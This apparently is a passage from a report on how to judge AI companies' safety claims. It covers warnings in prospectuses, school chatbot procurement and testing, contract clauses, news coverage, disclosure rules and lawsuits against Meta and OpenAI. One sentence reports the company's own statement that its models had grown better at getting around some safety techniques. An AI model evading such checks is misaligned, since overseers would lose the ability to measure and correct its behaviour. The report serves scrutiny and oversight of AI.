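No leading AI company appears to offer a public warranty that pays users when a chatbot harms them, like the $1 million contract in the school example. Companies might struggle to back one for the worst disasters. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A capped warranty for a homework chatbot would avoid this problem, so a school can reasonably ask for one.

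The best-known statement with legal consequences is the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

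Investors can sue if a company's prospectus hides a risk, but they have little reason to sue because it lists too many. Legal liability therefore adds credibility when a company reassures investors, and much less when it warns them. A prospectus also has a different audience from a safety report. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else.

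### Are warnings about AI admissions or advertising?

When AI companies warn that their products might kill everyone, some people take the warning as an admission against interest, meaning a statement so damaging to the speaker that it is probably sincere. Others think it is advertising, because a model that dangerous must also be powerful.

The first reason to think the warnings are sincere is that they can hurt the company that makes them. They can frighten customers and encourage regulation. Investors may also pay less for a company that might put safety before profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raises this possibility about Anthropic, which has a legal duty to balance the two. Some warnings also make the company look bad, so its marketing department is unlikely to have chosen them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills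 all humans within the decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. He was agreeing with a researcher who had just quit Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

Employees express similar fears in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

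This is fairly strong evidence that many of the people closest to the technology are sincerely worried. If the warnings were only a sales pitch, employees would have no reason to repeat them to one another, or to accuse their own executives. But the sources chose to talk to a reporter, and they may be more worried than their colleagues. The report also can't show why executives issue public warnings, since an executive can believe a warning and still value the publicity.

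The case for seeing the warnings as advertising is that companies have given up little by making them and have benefited. The State of AI argues that for five years, talk of extinction did Anthropic very little harm and helped set it apart from competitors. Amodei himself has said that putting safety first reassured corporate buyers. Warnings can also earn a company marks in the AI Safety Index. Even restricting Mythos brought publicity, because what such models could do alarmed leaders in finance, technology and government. A warning about the distant future can also distract from present faults, such as a self-harm alert that arrives a day late.

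Anthropic's prospectus is mixed evidence on whether its safety warnings are marketing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If extinction warnings were mainly meant to impress investors, Anthropic should have emphasized them in the prospectus. But stressing danger in public and playing it down to investors is also what one would expect from marketing tailored to each audience, though lawyers' caution could explain the difference too. The prospectus also included a specific warning that doesn't flatter the company's competence. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

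What a company gives up when its warnings conflict with its interests is better evidence than the warnings themselves. Suppose 90% of sincerely worried companies would issue public warnings, and so would 60% of companies that only want to look powerful. Someone who starts out undecided should then put the chance of sincerity at 60% after hearing a warning. If 30% of the worried companies would hold back a finished, profitable model while competitors released theirs, but only 3% of the others would, seeing a company do that should raise the same person's estimate from 50% to 91%. (All four percentages are invented.)

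The record so far is mixed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither statement shows how much money either company gave up. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause alone. A sincerely worried company could do the same if it believed that pausing alone would make things worse, but it should then push hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's efforts fall short of what its own argument requires.

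Internal documents would be more revealing. The public speeches are probably sincere if board papers and safety reviews give the same estimates of danger. Marketing plans that schedule the warnings around product launches and fundraising would show that the company is using them as advertising. Anyone could check the dates of public warnings, but this would be a weaker test because new models bring both publicity and real discoveries of danger, and either could explain a warning near a launch.

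An experiment could measure whether warnings help sell AI products. Researchers could show business buyers two descriptions of the same product, one with the company's warning about its technology, and ask how much they would pay for each. If buyers would pay more when the warning is included, it works as advertising, whether or not the company believes it.

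## Using the checks in a purchase and in a news story

Suppose a school district is considering a tutoring chatbot that its vendor advertises as "safe for children". (The district, the vendor and all their figures are fictional.) According to *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026), a vendor selling to a US district usually has to sign a data-handling agreement, answer security questions, and pass legal and privacy reviews. These reviews mainly cover data handling, so a chatbot could pass them all and still give a pupil dangerous advice. The district needs to check the safety claim separately.

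### Documents to request

The district should first ask what the vendor means by "safe" and which tests support the claim, including any that the vendor didn't publish. If an outside laboratory did the testing, the district also needs the full report and the laboratory's contract.

School districts outside England can also ask vendors for the documents described in the English Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated in January 2026. The standards call for a risk assessment of every product, a formal complaints procedure and a published protocol for mental health crises. They also expect suppliers to back any claim about their tools with "robust and transparent evidence". A vendor that sells to English schools should have these documents ready.

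Some vendors publish a table showing how they meet the standards. Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, did so nine days after the January update. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department on the standards, so they presumably understand them well, but the company was assessing its own product. A district should ask for the evidence behind each row. It should also check which rows apply, because the standards on filtering and on pupils' distress cover only products that pupils use.

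The Southern Regional Education Board, a consortium of 16 US states, has a checklist for schools buying AI, *AI Tool Procurement, Implementation and Evaluation*. It suggests asking the vendor to name at least three schools or other education bodies that use the tool. Vendors will pick satisfied customers, so schools should also ask for a customer that cancelled. CITE's *AI Implementation Checklist Companion Guide*, for California schools, recommends getting answers in writing and treating unclear ones as unresolved.

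The vendor's finances matter too, because a bankrupt company can't honour a warranty. Los Angeles schools paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later went bankrupt and whose founder faced fraud charges.

### The test before purchase

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells federal agencies to test AI products before awarding a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable". For independent evaluations, agencies must use their own data, keep it from the vendor and make it as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use. These rules don't bind school districts, but the reason for them applies equally to a district buying a chatbot. A vendor that knows the test prompts can fix its answers to those prompts without fixing its answers to similar ones.

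The English standards are a good source of test cases. They call for filters that catch misspellings, abbreviations, images and several languages, and that keep working throughout a long conversation and when a pupil logs in to a school account from a phone. They also call for products to detect signs of distress, such as a pupil writing that "no one will help", and to alert the school's safeguarding lead. The district should check that the alert arrives and how long it takes, since ChatGPT's alerts to parents often came late.

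Some of the prompts should be harmless. A chatbot that refuses every question about puberty or the Holocaust would do well on a test made up only of dangerous prompts, but it would be a poor tutor.

Adults should run this test before any pupil uses the product. Leslie Eaves, who co-led SREB's work on AI, gives the same advice in Sequeira's article. The district should also decide beforehand what counts as a dangerous answer and how many it will tolerate.

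A classroom pilot can come next. Sumner County, Tennessee, tried an AI reading tool for five days in one classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, before deciding to continue. A pilot like this is a sensible way to find out whether a tool helps teachers, but it involves far too few conversations to establish that dangerous answers are rare.

### Is the test worth its cost?

Suppose the district thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot is safe. A safe chatbot would save a net $300,000, mostly in teachers' time, and an unsafe one would lose a net $1 million. A test that costs $30,000 passes 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones.

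Imagine 100 districts in this position, 60 with a safe product and 40 with an unsafe one. If they all buy without testing, they gain $18 million from the safe products and lose $40 million from the unsafe ones, an average loss of $220,000 per district. If they all test and buy only after a pass, 54 buy a safe product and eight buy an unsafe one. They gain $16.2 million, lose $8 million and spend $3 million on tests, which leaves an average gain of $52,000. In symbols, with each line showing one district's average result:

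Buy untested: 0.6 × $300,000 − 0.4 × $1,000,000 = −$220,000

Test, then buy on a pass: 0.6 × 0.9 × $300,000 − 0.4 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 − $30,000 = $52,000

The district can also decline to buy, which costs nothing. Testing is the best of the three options under these assumptions, but changing just one of them can make another option better.

| Assumption | Figure used | When walking away is better | When buying untested is better |
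|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe products that pass | 20% | Above 33% | Never |
| Safe products that pass | 90% | Below 61% | Never |
| Chance that the product is safe | 60% | Below 49% | Above 93% |
| Loss from an unsafe product | $1 million | Above $1.65 million | Below $150,000 |
| Cost of the test | $30,000 | Above $82,000 | Never |

The share of unsafe products that pass is probably the hardest of these figures to estimate, and a small concession to the vendor can raise it a lot. Suppose the district lets a vendor that fails retake the test once at its own expense. If the two results are independent, 36% of unsafe products and 99% of safe ones will pass at least once, and the average gain will fall to about $4,000. A vendor that fixes a fault deserves another chance, but the district should use new prompts and count the earlier failure as evidence.

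The starting estimate also matters. The school in the earlier example put the chance that its chatbot was safe at 30%. A district with the same estimate would lose $89,000 on average if it tested the chatbot and bought it after a pass, so it should either turn the chatbot down or find a stricter test.

Large school districts sometimes decide against using AI. New York City and Los Angeles schools introduced AI moratoriums in September 2026, according to the campaign page for the Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*. The policy proposes that districts require independent evidence before pupils use any AI product. Worobec and Cruickshank (2026), in *SPS Takes Microsoft Money to Push Generative AI in Classrooms*, report that the moratoriums last a year, and that Seattle's schools meanwhile accepted a $75,000 grant from Microsoft and three years of its Copilot assistant.

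Offering a product for free doesn't make it safer. If the licence in the example costs $100,000 and the vendor waives the fee, a buyer who doesn't test the product still loses $120,000 on average.

The calculation also treats harm to a child as a sum of money that other pupils' gains can offset, which many parents would reject. Of the 62 products the districts buy after a pass, eight (about 13%) are unsafe, and a school board may reasonably find that rate too high whatever the average gain.

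### Contract terms

**Warranty.** The contract should include a version of the safety claim that the district can test, such as "With pupil settings on, the chatbot will give a dangerous answer, as defined in Annex A, to fewer than 1% of the prompts in the district's test. If it fails, the vendor will refund the year's fee and pay the cost of replacing it."

Australia's government has published model clauses that take a similar approach for custom-built AI. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) explains that the seller must meet the buyer's "intended use" and written requirements. This gives the buyer little protection if it only writes "safe" in the requirements. JWS (2025), a commercial law firm, calls the clauses "quite buyer friendly" and expects sellers to ask for changes, especially to cover the buyer's own responsibilities. The warranty may no longer apply if a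 district alters the chatbot's settings, so the contract should list which changes the district can make.

**Notice of model changes.** In early 2026 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, drafted a standard clause for AI contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required vendors to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a major new model for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before withdrawing the old model. That would be long enough for a district to repeat its test. The draft would also have required notice of changes that weaken safeguards, but only within seven days after the vendor identifies them, so a thousand pupils could have used the weakened version before the district learned of the change.

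A district should therefore ask for notice before such a change, and the right to return to the previous version if the new one fails. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to include a similar right. Vendors tend to resist long notice periods. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a software vendor's guide, suggests a compromise of 30 days for non-critical changes and at least 60 for high-risk uses. The contract should also let the vendor fix a dangerous fault at once, because waiting would put pupils at risk.

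**Incident reporting.** GSA's draft gave vendors 72 hours to report an incident, and PubK Group lists the same deadline among the requirements of the revised version. But the draft took its definition of "incident" from federal information security law, which is mainly about threats to data and computer systems, so a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm might not count. The district should write its own definition that includes dangerous answers and failed alerts, and ask the vendor to report serious incidents at other schools too.

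**Suspension and cancellation.** Under GSA's draft, the government could suspend use of a system until the vendor had fixed it. Industry objected to much of that draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June revision, then still a proposal, requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government terminates a contract for cause. A fair contract for a school might let it suspend the chatbot immediately, give the vendor 30 days to fix it, and cancel with a refund for the unused period if the vendor doesn't. Schools that bought Evolv's scanners had to rely on a regulator's settlement to get out of their contracts, and some didn't qualify.

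Copying government clauses word for word can backfire. Under GSA's first draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" based on the vendor's discretionary policies. A federal agency might want this, but a tutoring chatbot has to refuse some requests.

If good terms cut the district's loss from an unsafe product from $1 million to $400,000, the average gain from testing first rises from $52,000 to $100,000. But a refund can't undo harm to a pupil, so the terms that prevent harm (notice, testing and suspension) matter more than this figure suggests.

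One district may have too little bargaining power to get all of these terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* proposes that states write model clauses covering audit rights and termination. California's schools already have a shared privacy agreement, with a searchable list of vendors that have signed it. But model clauses help only if they are well worded. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells questions whether the EU's versions are effective.

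### Monitoring after the purchase

The district should repeat its hidden test whenever the model changes, and otherwise two to four times a year, the Office of Management and Budget's example frequency. It needs new prompts each time because the vendor may see the old ones in its logs.

A dashboard with no alerts could mean that no pupil was in distress or that the detector had stopped working. To check, a staff member can type a distressed message from a test account each month and see whether the safeguarding lead hears about it. Pupils and teachers also need an easy way to report bad answers, since they notice problems that tests miss. Sequeira describes a classroom where pupils noticed an AI tool misreading and unfairly penalising English learners.

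Closer monitoring also means more surveillance of pupils. Under the English standards, products should record prompts and responses and report on each learner's engagement. Students and parents in Arizona and Kansas have sued districts, saying that Gaggle, a program that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of danger, violates their constitutional rights. A district can limit the intrusion by restricting who reads the logs and deleting them after a fixed period, except for records of any incident it is investigating.

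The $300,000 gain also needs checking, because a chatbot that doesn't help pupils isn't worth even a small risk. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* suggests deciding in advance how to measure improvement after 90 days or a semester. At the same time, the district should set its conditions for ending the contract, before staff come to depend on the product.

### How closely AI news follows company announcements

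A reporter who receives an AI company's safety announcement has less time than the district and usually can't run a test before the deadline, so the easiest story to write is one that repeats the press release.

News coverage of AI followed companies closely even before ChatGPT existed. A 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets found that nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives (Reuters Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later Reuters Institute review, adds that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Outlets also rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem, according to *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*.

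These figures don't show that the articles were wrong, since a new product is news and the company is an obvious source for facts about it. The figures also cover all kinds of AI stories, so they can't show how reporters handled safety claims.

More recent studies have found more criticism. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo. It describes the reporting as more critical than people had assumed, though much of it treated the advance of AI as inevitable. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news emphasises caution about AI more than news elsewhere does. Stories about politics were the most negative, and those about media, entertainment and law were also negative. But North American news is more negative in general, which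 accounts for much of the difference.

Critical coverage can still follow the industry's agenda. An article about a company's warning that AI could kill everyone is very negative, but the company chose the topic and the day. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* compares AI coverage to a shock wave that follows each announcement of a model or study. The number of articles about a safety claim that include evidence the company didn't supply would be a better measure of independence than negative tone.

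### Reporting a safety announcement

Suppose a fictional lab announces that its new chatbot is "our safest yet" and gives 40% fewer harmful answers than the last one.

The reporter should first attribute the figure to its source in the same sentence, as in "In the lab's own tests, the new chatbot gave 40% fewer harmful answers." Many readers will still remember a plausible claim and forget who made it, so the article also needs to assess the claim.

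The reporter needs the comparison that the announcement leaves out. A 40% drop could mean that harmful answers fell from 5% to 3% of the total, or from 0.05% to 0.03%. The number of prompts matters too. If the lab used 100, the failures may have fallen from five to three, which could easily be chance. A fall from 50 to 30 on 1,000 prompts is much less likely to be chance. The reporter should also ask how competitors' chatbots did on the same test and whether the new one refuses more harmless questions. If people use the new chatbot twice as much as the old one, it will give 20% more harmful answers in total despite the lower rate.

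Next, the reporter needs comment from someone who has no financial tie to the lab and has read the technical report. An expert who has seen only the press release can offer little beyond general optimism or worry. If nobody independent can read the report before the deadline, the reporter should say so in the article and return to the story later.

The headline shouldn't claim more than the article does. "New chatbot is safer" presents the lab's conclusion as fact. "Lab says new chatbot gives fewer harmful answers" is accurate, and if the lab hasn't released its test, it's worth adding "but hasn't published the test".

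In December 2026, Microsoft made safety and privacy commitments to schools. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* calls them pledges in its headline, which also mentions that some observers want more. The article opens with a New York parent who has campaigned for a moratorium and who became alarmed when AI reading assessments began to replace books in her son's classroom. Her story explains why parents object to AI in schools, but it isn't evidence about whether Microsoft's safeguards work, and critics' claims need checking as carefully as the company's.

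Finally, the reporter should look up the lab's last few safety announcements and check what happened to each promise. A sentence such as "The lab made a similar promise in March and has not published the results" may be more useful to readers than another quotation. The reporter can also note new promises in a calendar to check later. Microsoft's commitments, for instance, will be easier to judge after a school year than on the day of the announcement.

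### Disclosing the outlet's own deals

The outlet may have a financial interest in the story. The Associated Press and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, have licensed material to OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and later licensed its articles to Amazon. A lawsuit is also a conflict of interest, since a newspaper could benefit if the company it is suing looks bad.

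Readers need to know about an outlet's deal with an AI company so they can take it into account, even though the deal doesn't prove that the coverage is biased and the reporter may have had no part in it. A useful disclosure is specific and appears near the first mention of the company, for example "OpenAI pays this newspaper's owner to use its articles." Words like "partner" are too vague, as they are in labels on sponsored content. The outlet should also include the disclosure in stories about the company's competitors, because an article about Anthropic's failures could help OpenAI.

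Advertising is harder to disclose because a large outlet may carry thousands of automatically placed advertisements and be unable to list them all. It can still disclose that the company in the story recently bought a sponsored article or an event from it, though the reporter may have to ask the advertising department. Trade publications often earn money from both buyers and sellers. For example, the Education Week page that carries Sequeira's story about schools struggling to choose AI products also promotes a webinar that teaches marketers how to reach "the right early learning buyers".

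## Writing rules for labels and safety claims

A parent who downloads a chatbot can't negotiate a contract the way a school district can, so the parent has to rely on government rules. The table compares the main options.

| Rule | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure labels | Readers not knowing that a company paid | Belief in the claim, which labels lower only slightly |
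| Ban on deceptive claims | Specific claims that mislead buyers | Praise too vague to test |
| Duty to hold evidence | Factual claims with nothing behind them | Disagreement over which tests are good enough |
| Limits on generic words and seals | "Safe" with no explanation; badges anyone can buy | Images, music and questions that suggest safety |
| Compulsory publication | Silence about known dangers | Documents that nobody checks |

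### The duty to disclose payment

In the United States, a company that pays for an endorsement has to make sure the audience can tell. The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, require disclosure of any connection that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Free products and travel count as connections, as money does, so a guest at OpenAI's Hudson Valley retreat who promoted its work tool would normally need to disclose who paid for the trip. The guides explain how the FTC applies a general ban on deceptive practices but aren't law themselves, so the FTC still has to show that hiding a particular payment was likely to mislead people.

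The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which the guides define as "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. If a video makes its claim in both sound and pictures, the disclosure should appear in both. On social media it should be "unavoidable". An advertiser that targets a particular group must also use words that the group understands, so a chatbot advertisement aimed at 13-year-olds needs a label they can understand. That may be hard to achieve, because labels hardly raised recognition among minors in the experiments that Eisend and colleagues pooled.

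This standard is hard to meet with adults too, since most readers in the banking experiment missed even the plainest label. A regulator could set a target for how many readers notice a label and leave the design to publishers. For example, the regulator could show each common label format to 400 people and approve the format only if at least half of them can say afterwards that a company paid for the article.

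In its guide to native advertising, the FTC asks advertisers to keep the label when other people republish an article on social media, which would help with previews that drop the label. But in its guide for influencers, it accepts a brand name followed by "Partner" on platforms where space is short. Readers recognise this kind of wording least, and the FTC could withdraw the option without a new law.

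### Disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Experiments on labels usually show everyone the same message, so they can't test whether people change their message when they disclose a payment. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by letting advisers choose what to say.

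About 150 students took part, some as advisers and some as estimators. The estimators saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing the values accurately. The advisers could examine the jars closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested value. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the guess was high, and the estimators were told this in only one of those two groups.

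| What advisers earned more for | Average value suggested | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 when they didn't know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses still went up by about $1.

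Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or because they feel that an honest warning has earned them the right to. Their later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), returns to both explanations and reports that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side is a remedy. A regulator could apply this by requiring any advertisement that calls a chatbot safe to show the latest independent test result next to the claim.

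Later studies disagree on how general the effect is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition helps less with safety claims, because customers who never learn whether a claim was true can't punish the company that made it.

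*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews other experiments in which feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the criticism is plausible because influencers who promote a chatbot usually believe at least some of what they say.

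The coin experiment resembles influencer posts more closely than advertisements that lawyers have approved. An influencer who has typed #ad may feel free to praise a product more warmly. Researchers could test this by asking influencers to write posts about the same chatbot with and without the tag, then having other people rate the strength of the safety claims. Unlike the students, though, influencers and the companies that pay them can face penalties for a false claim, which makes a label safer.

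### Deception and substantiation

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone suffered harm. It judges the overall impression, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true, or because it leaves out an important fact. The FTC also presumes that claims about safety matter to buyers.

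The advertiser must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it (substantiation). If the advertiser claims a level of proof, as in "tests show", it needs at least that much. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is needed by considering the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would expect.

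This rule suits safety claims well because it is easier for the FTC to prove that a vendor had no basis for a claim than to prove the claim false. Suppose a vendor claims that its homework chatbot gives dangerous answers no more than once in 100,000 conversations. The FTC might need hundreds of thousands of conversations to disprove that, but to show that the vendor had no basis for saying it, the FTC only needs to demand the vendor's tests and find that there were none, or that they consisted of just 500 conversations with no dangerous answers.

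The rule can't do much about "Safety is a key part of the experience", because courts treat vague praise as puffery, or boasting that no reasonable buyer takes as fact. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2021, the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's main way of winning refunds for customers directly in court. A state may also end up without a penalty, as Texas did when it settled with Pieces Technologies. But many states' consumer laws allow fines for each violation, and those fines can be enormous.

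### What juries found about Meta's statements

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. According to the state's own account, the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), Meta presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts. The state's Unfair Practices Act prohibits false advertising and misleading statements about goods and services, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026).

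Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 a jury found Meta had made false or misleading statements. The jury also found that Meta had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. It counted 75,000 violations, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each brought the total to $375 million. That total covers Meta's conduct as well as its statements.

In August, a judge ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Meta must also regularly show users screens that explain its protective features and the tools for dealing with inappropriate comments. If the screens also explained what those features can't do, they would work more like a forewarning than a label. Meta said it would appeal and was confident in its record of protecting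 teenagers. The two sums total $942 million, less than six days of the company's 2025 profit.

A second New Mexico case, over what Facebook had said about privacy and content moderation, cost Meta far more. In September, a jury found about 43.9 million violations of the same act. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion, but in October the judge cut it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook kept making such promises after employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but did so for only two apps out of thousands.

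The second jury found almost 600 times as many violations as the first. On some counts, it found 2.1 million, roughly one for each resident of the state. At $5,000 per violation, a vendor whose single advertisement with a false safety claim reaches a million parents would owe $5,000 if the court counts advertisements and $5 billion if it counts parents. A legislature that writes such a law for AI companies should specify which one courts must count.

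Meta argues that the larger count is unjustified. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) quotes a Meta lawyer as saying that the jury didn't find that "any New Mexican heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them". This is a serious objection to counting the whole population, but a weaker objection to punishing the statements, since deception law is partly meant to stop false claims before they harm anyone. Meta is expected to appeal, so the $25 billion may shrink.

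The child-safety case suggests how to sue over safety claims, though neither verdict was about a chatbot. Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. New Mexico avoided this protection by suing over Meta's own conduct and statements. An AI company's advertisement is likewise its own speech, whatever courts decide about its chatbot's answers.

### What eight states allege about OpenAI

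On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, their core allegation is that OpenAI broke state laws on unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The states also allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

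OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson called for policies that cover "the entire AI industry", not one company (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Eight lawsuits are not eight independent investigations. The states share the same lawyers, and the complaints contain large identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The Iowa complaint also cites parents' lawsuits against OpenAI, which are themselves allegations. The states filed separately because each attorney general can then use the state's own consumer fraud law, as Iowa's attorney general explained in Opsahl (2026), *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. (Florida had already sued in June. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, reports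 that the state accuses OpenAI of aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe.)

The claim about testing may be the easiest to settle. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI's internal records should show how long the tests took, what the results were and whether anyone objected to a release. "Adequate" is a matter of judgement, so the states will do better if they can point to a specific statement that those records contradict. Their evidence may also predate ChatGPT for Teens, which came out in August. That wouldn't excuse earlier false claims, but a parent choosing a product now would learn less from a verdict about the older version.

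### A suit that treats the companies' warnings as true

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit is also about consumer protection, but it takes the opposite approach to the states'.

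The states allege that OpenAI made its product sound too safe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) instead quotes the companies' warnings of catastrophe and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and Anthropic's statement to investors about uninsurable harm.

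These quotations show only that the companies said such things, not that the danger is real or that building the models is illegal. The nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. Some of the incidents they cite come from news reports, and the court has not yet tested them.

The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this California law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but that case was about an insurer's treatment of doctors, which is a much narrower matter than halting an industry.

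### SB 53's rule on statements

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars companies that develop frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

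This rule would cover the claim "Our model can't help anyone build a biological weapon" but almost certainly not "Safe for teenagers", because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that harmed 500 teenagers in separate conversations would not meet that definition. Ordinary consumer law would still apply.

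Smaller frontier developers must also tell the truth, but only large ones face the law's civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation.

The attorney general may also have trouble finding out that a statement was false. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the California Legislature removed that requirement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will therefore depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, and insiders are probably the most likely to know that a public statement contradicts private test results. But a regulator that relies on them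 will miss false statements when staff are loyal to the company or believe the statements are true.

### The EU's green-claims rules as a model

The European Union has gone further with environmental advertising. Directive 2024/825, whose rules have applied since 27 September 2026, adds several practices to a list that is unlawful in all circumstances, and sets conditions for promises about the future. Similar rules for AI might look like this:

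| Rule for environmental claims | Possible rule for AI safety claims |
|---|---|
| No generic claim such as "eco-friendly" without recognised excellent performance | No "safe AI" without a recognised standard or a specific explanation beside it |
| No claim about a whole product that is true of only one part | No "safe chatbot" on the strength of a self-harm filter |
| No sustainability label unless it comes from a public authority or an independently monitored certification scheme | No safety badge that the vendor awards itself |
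| No promise about future performance without public, measurable targets and regular independent checks | No pledge to make a product safer without a figure, a deadline and an outside check |
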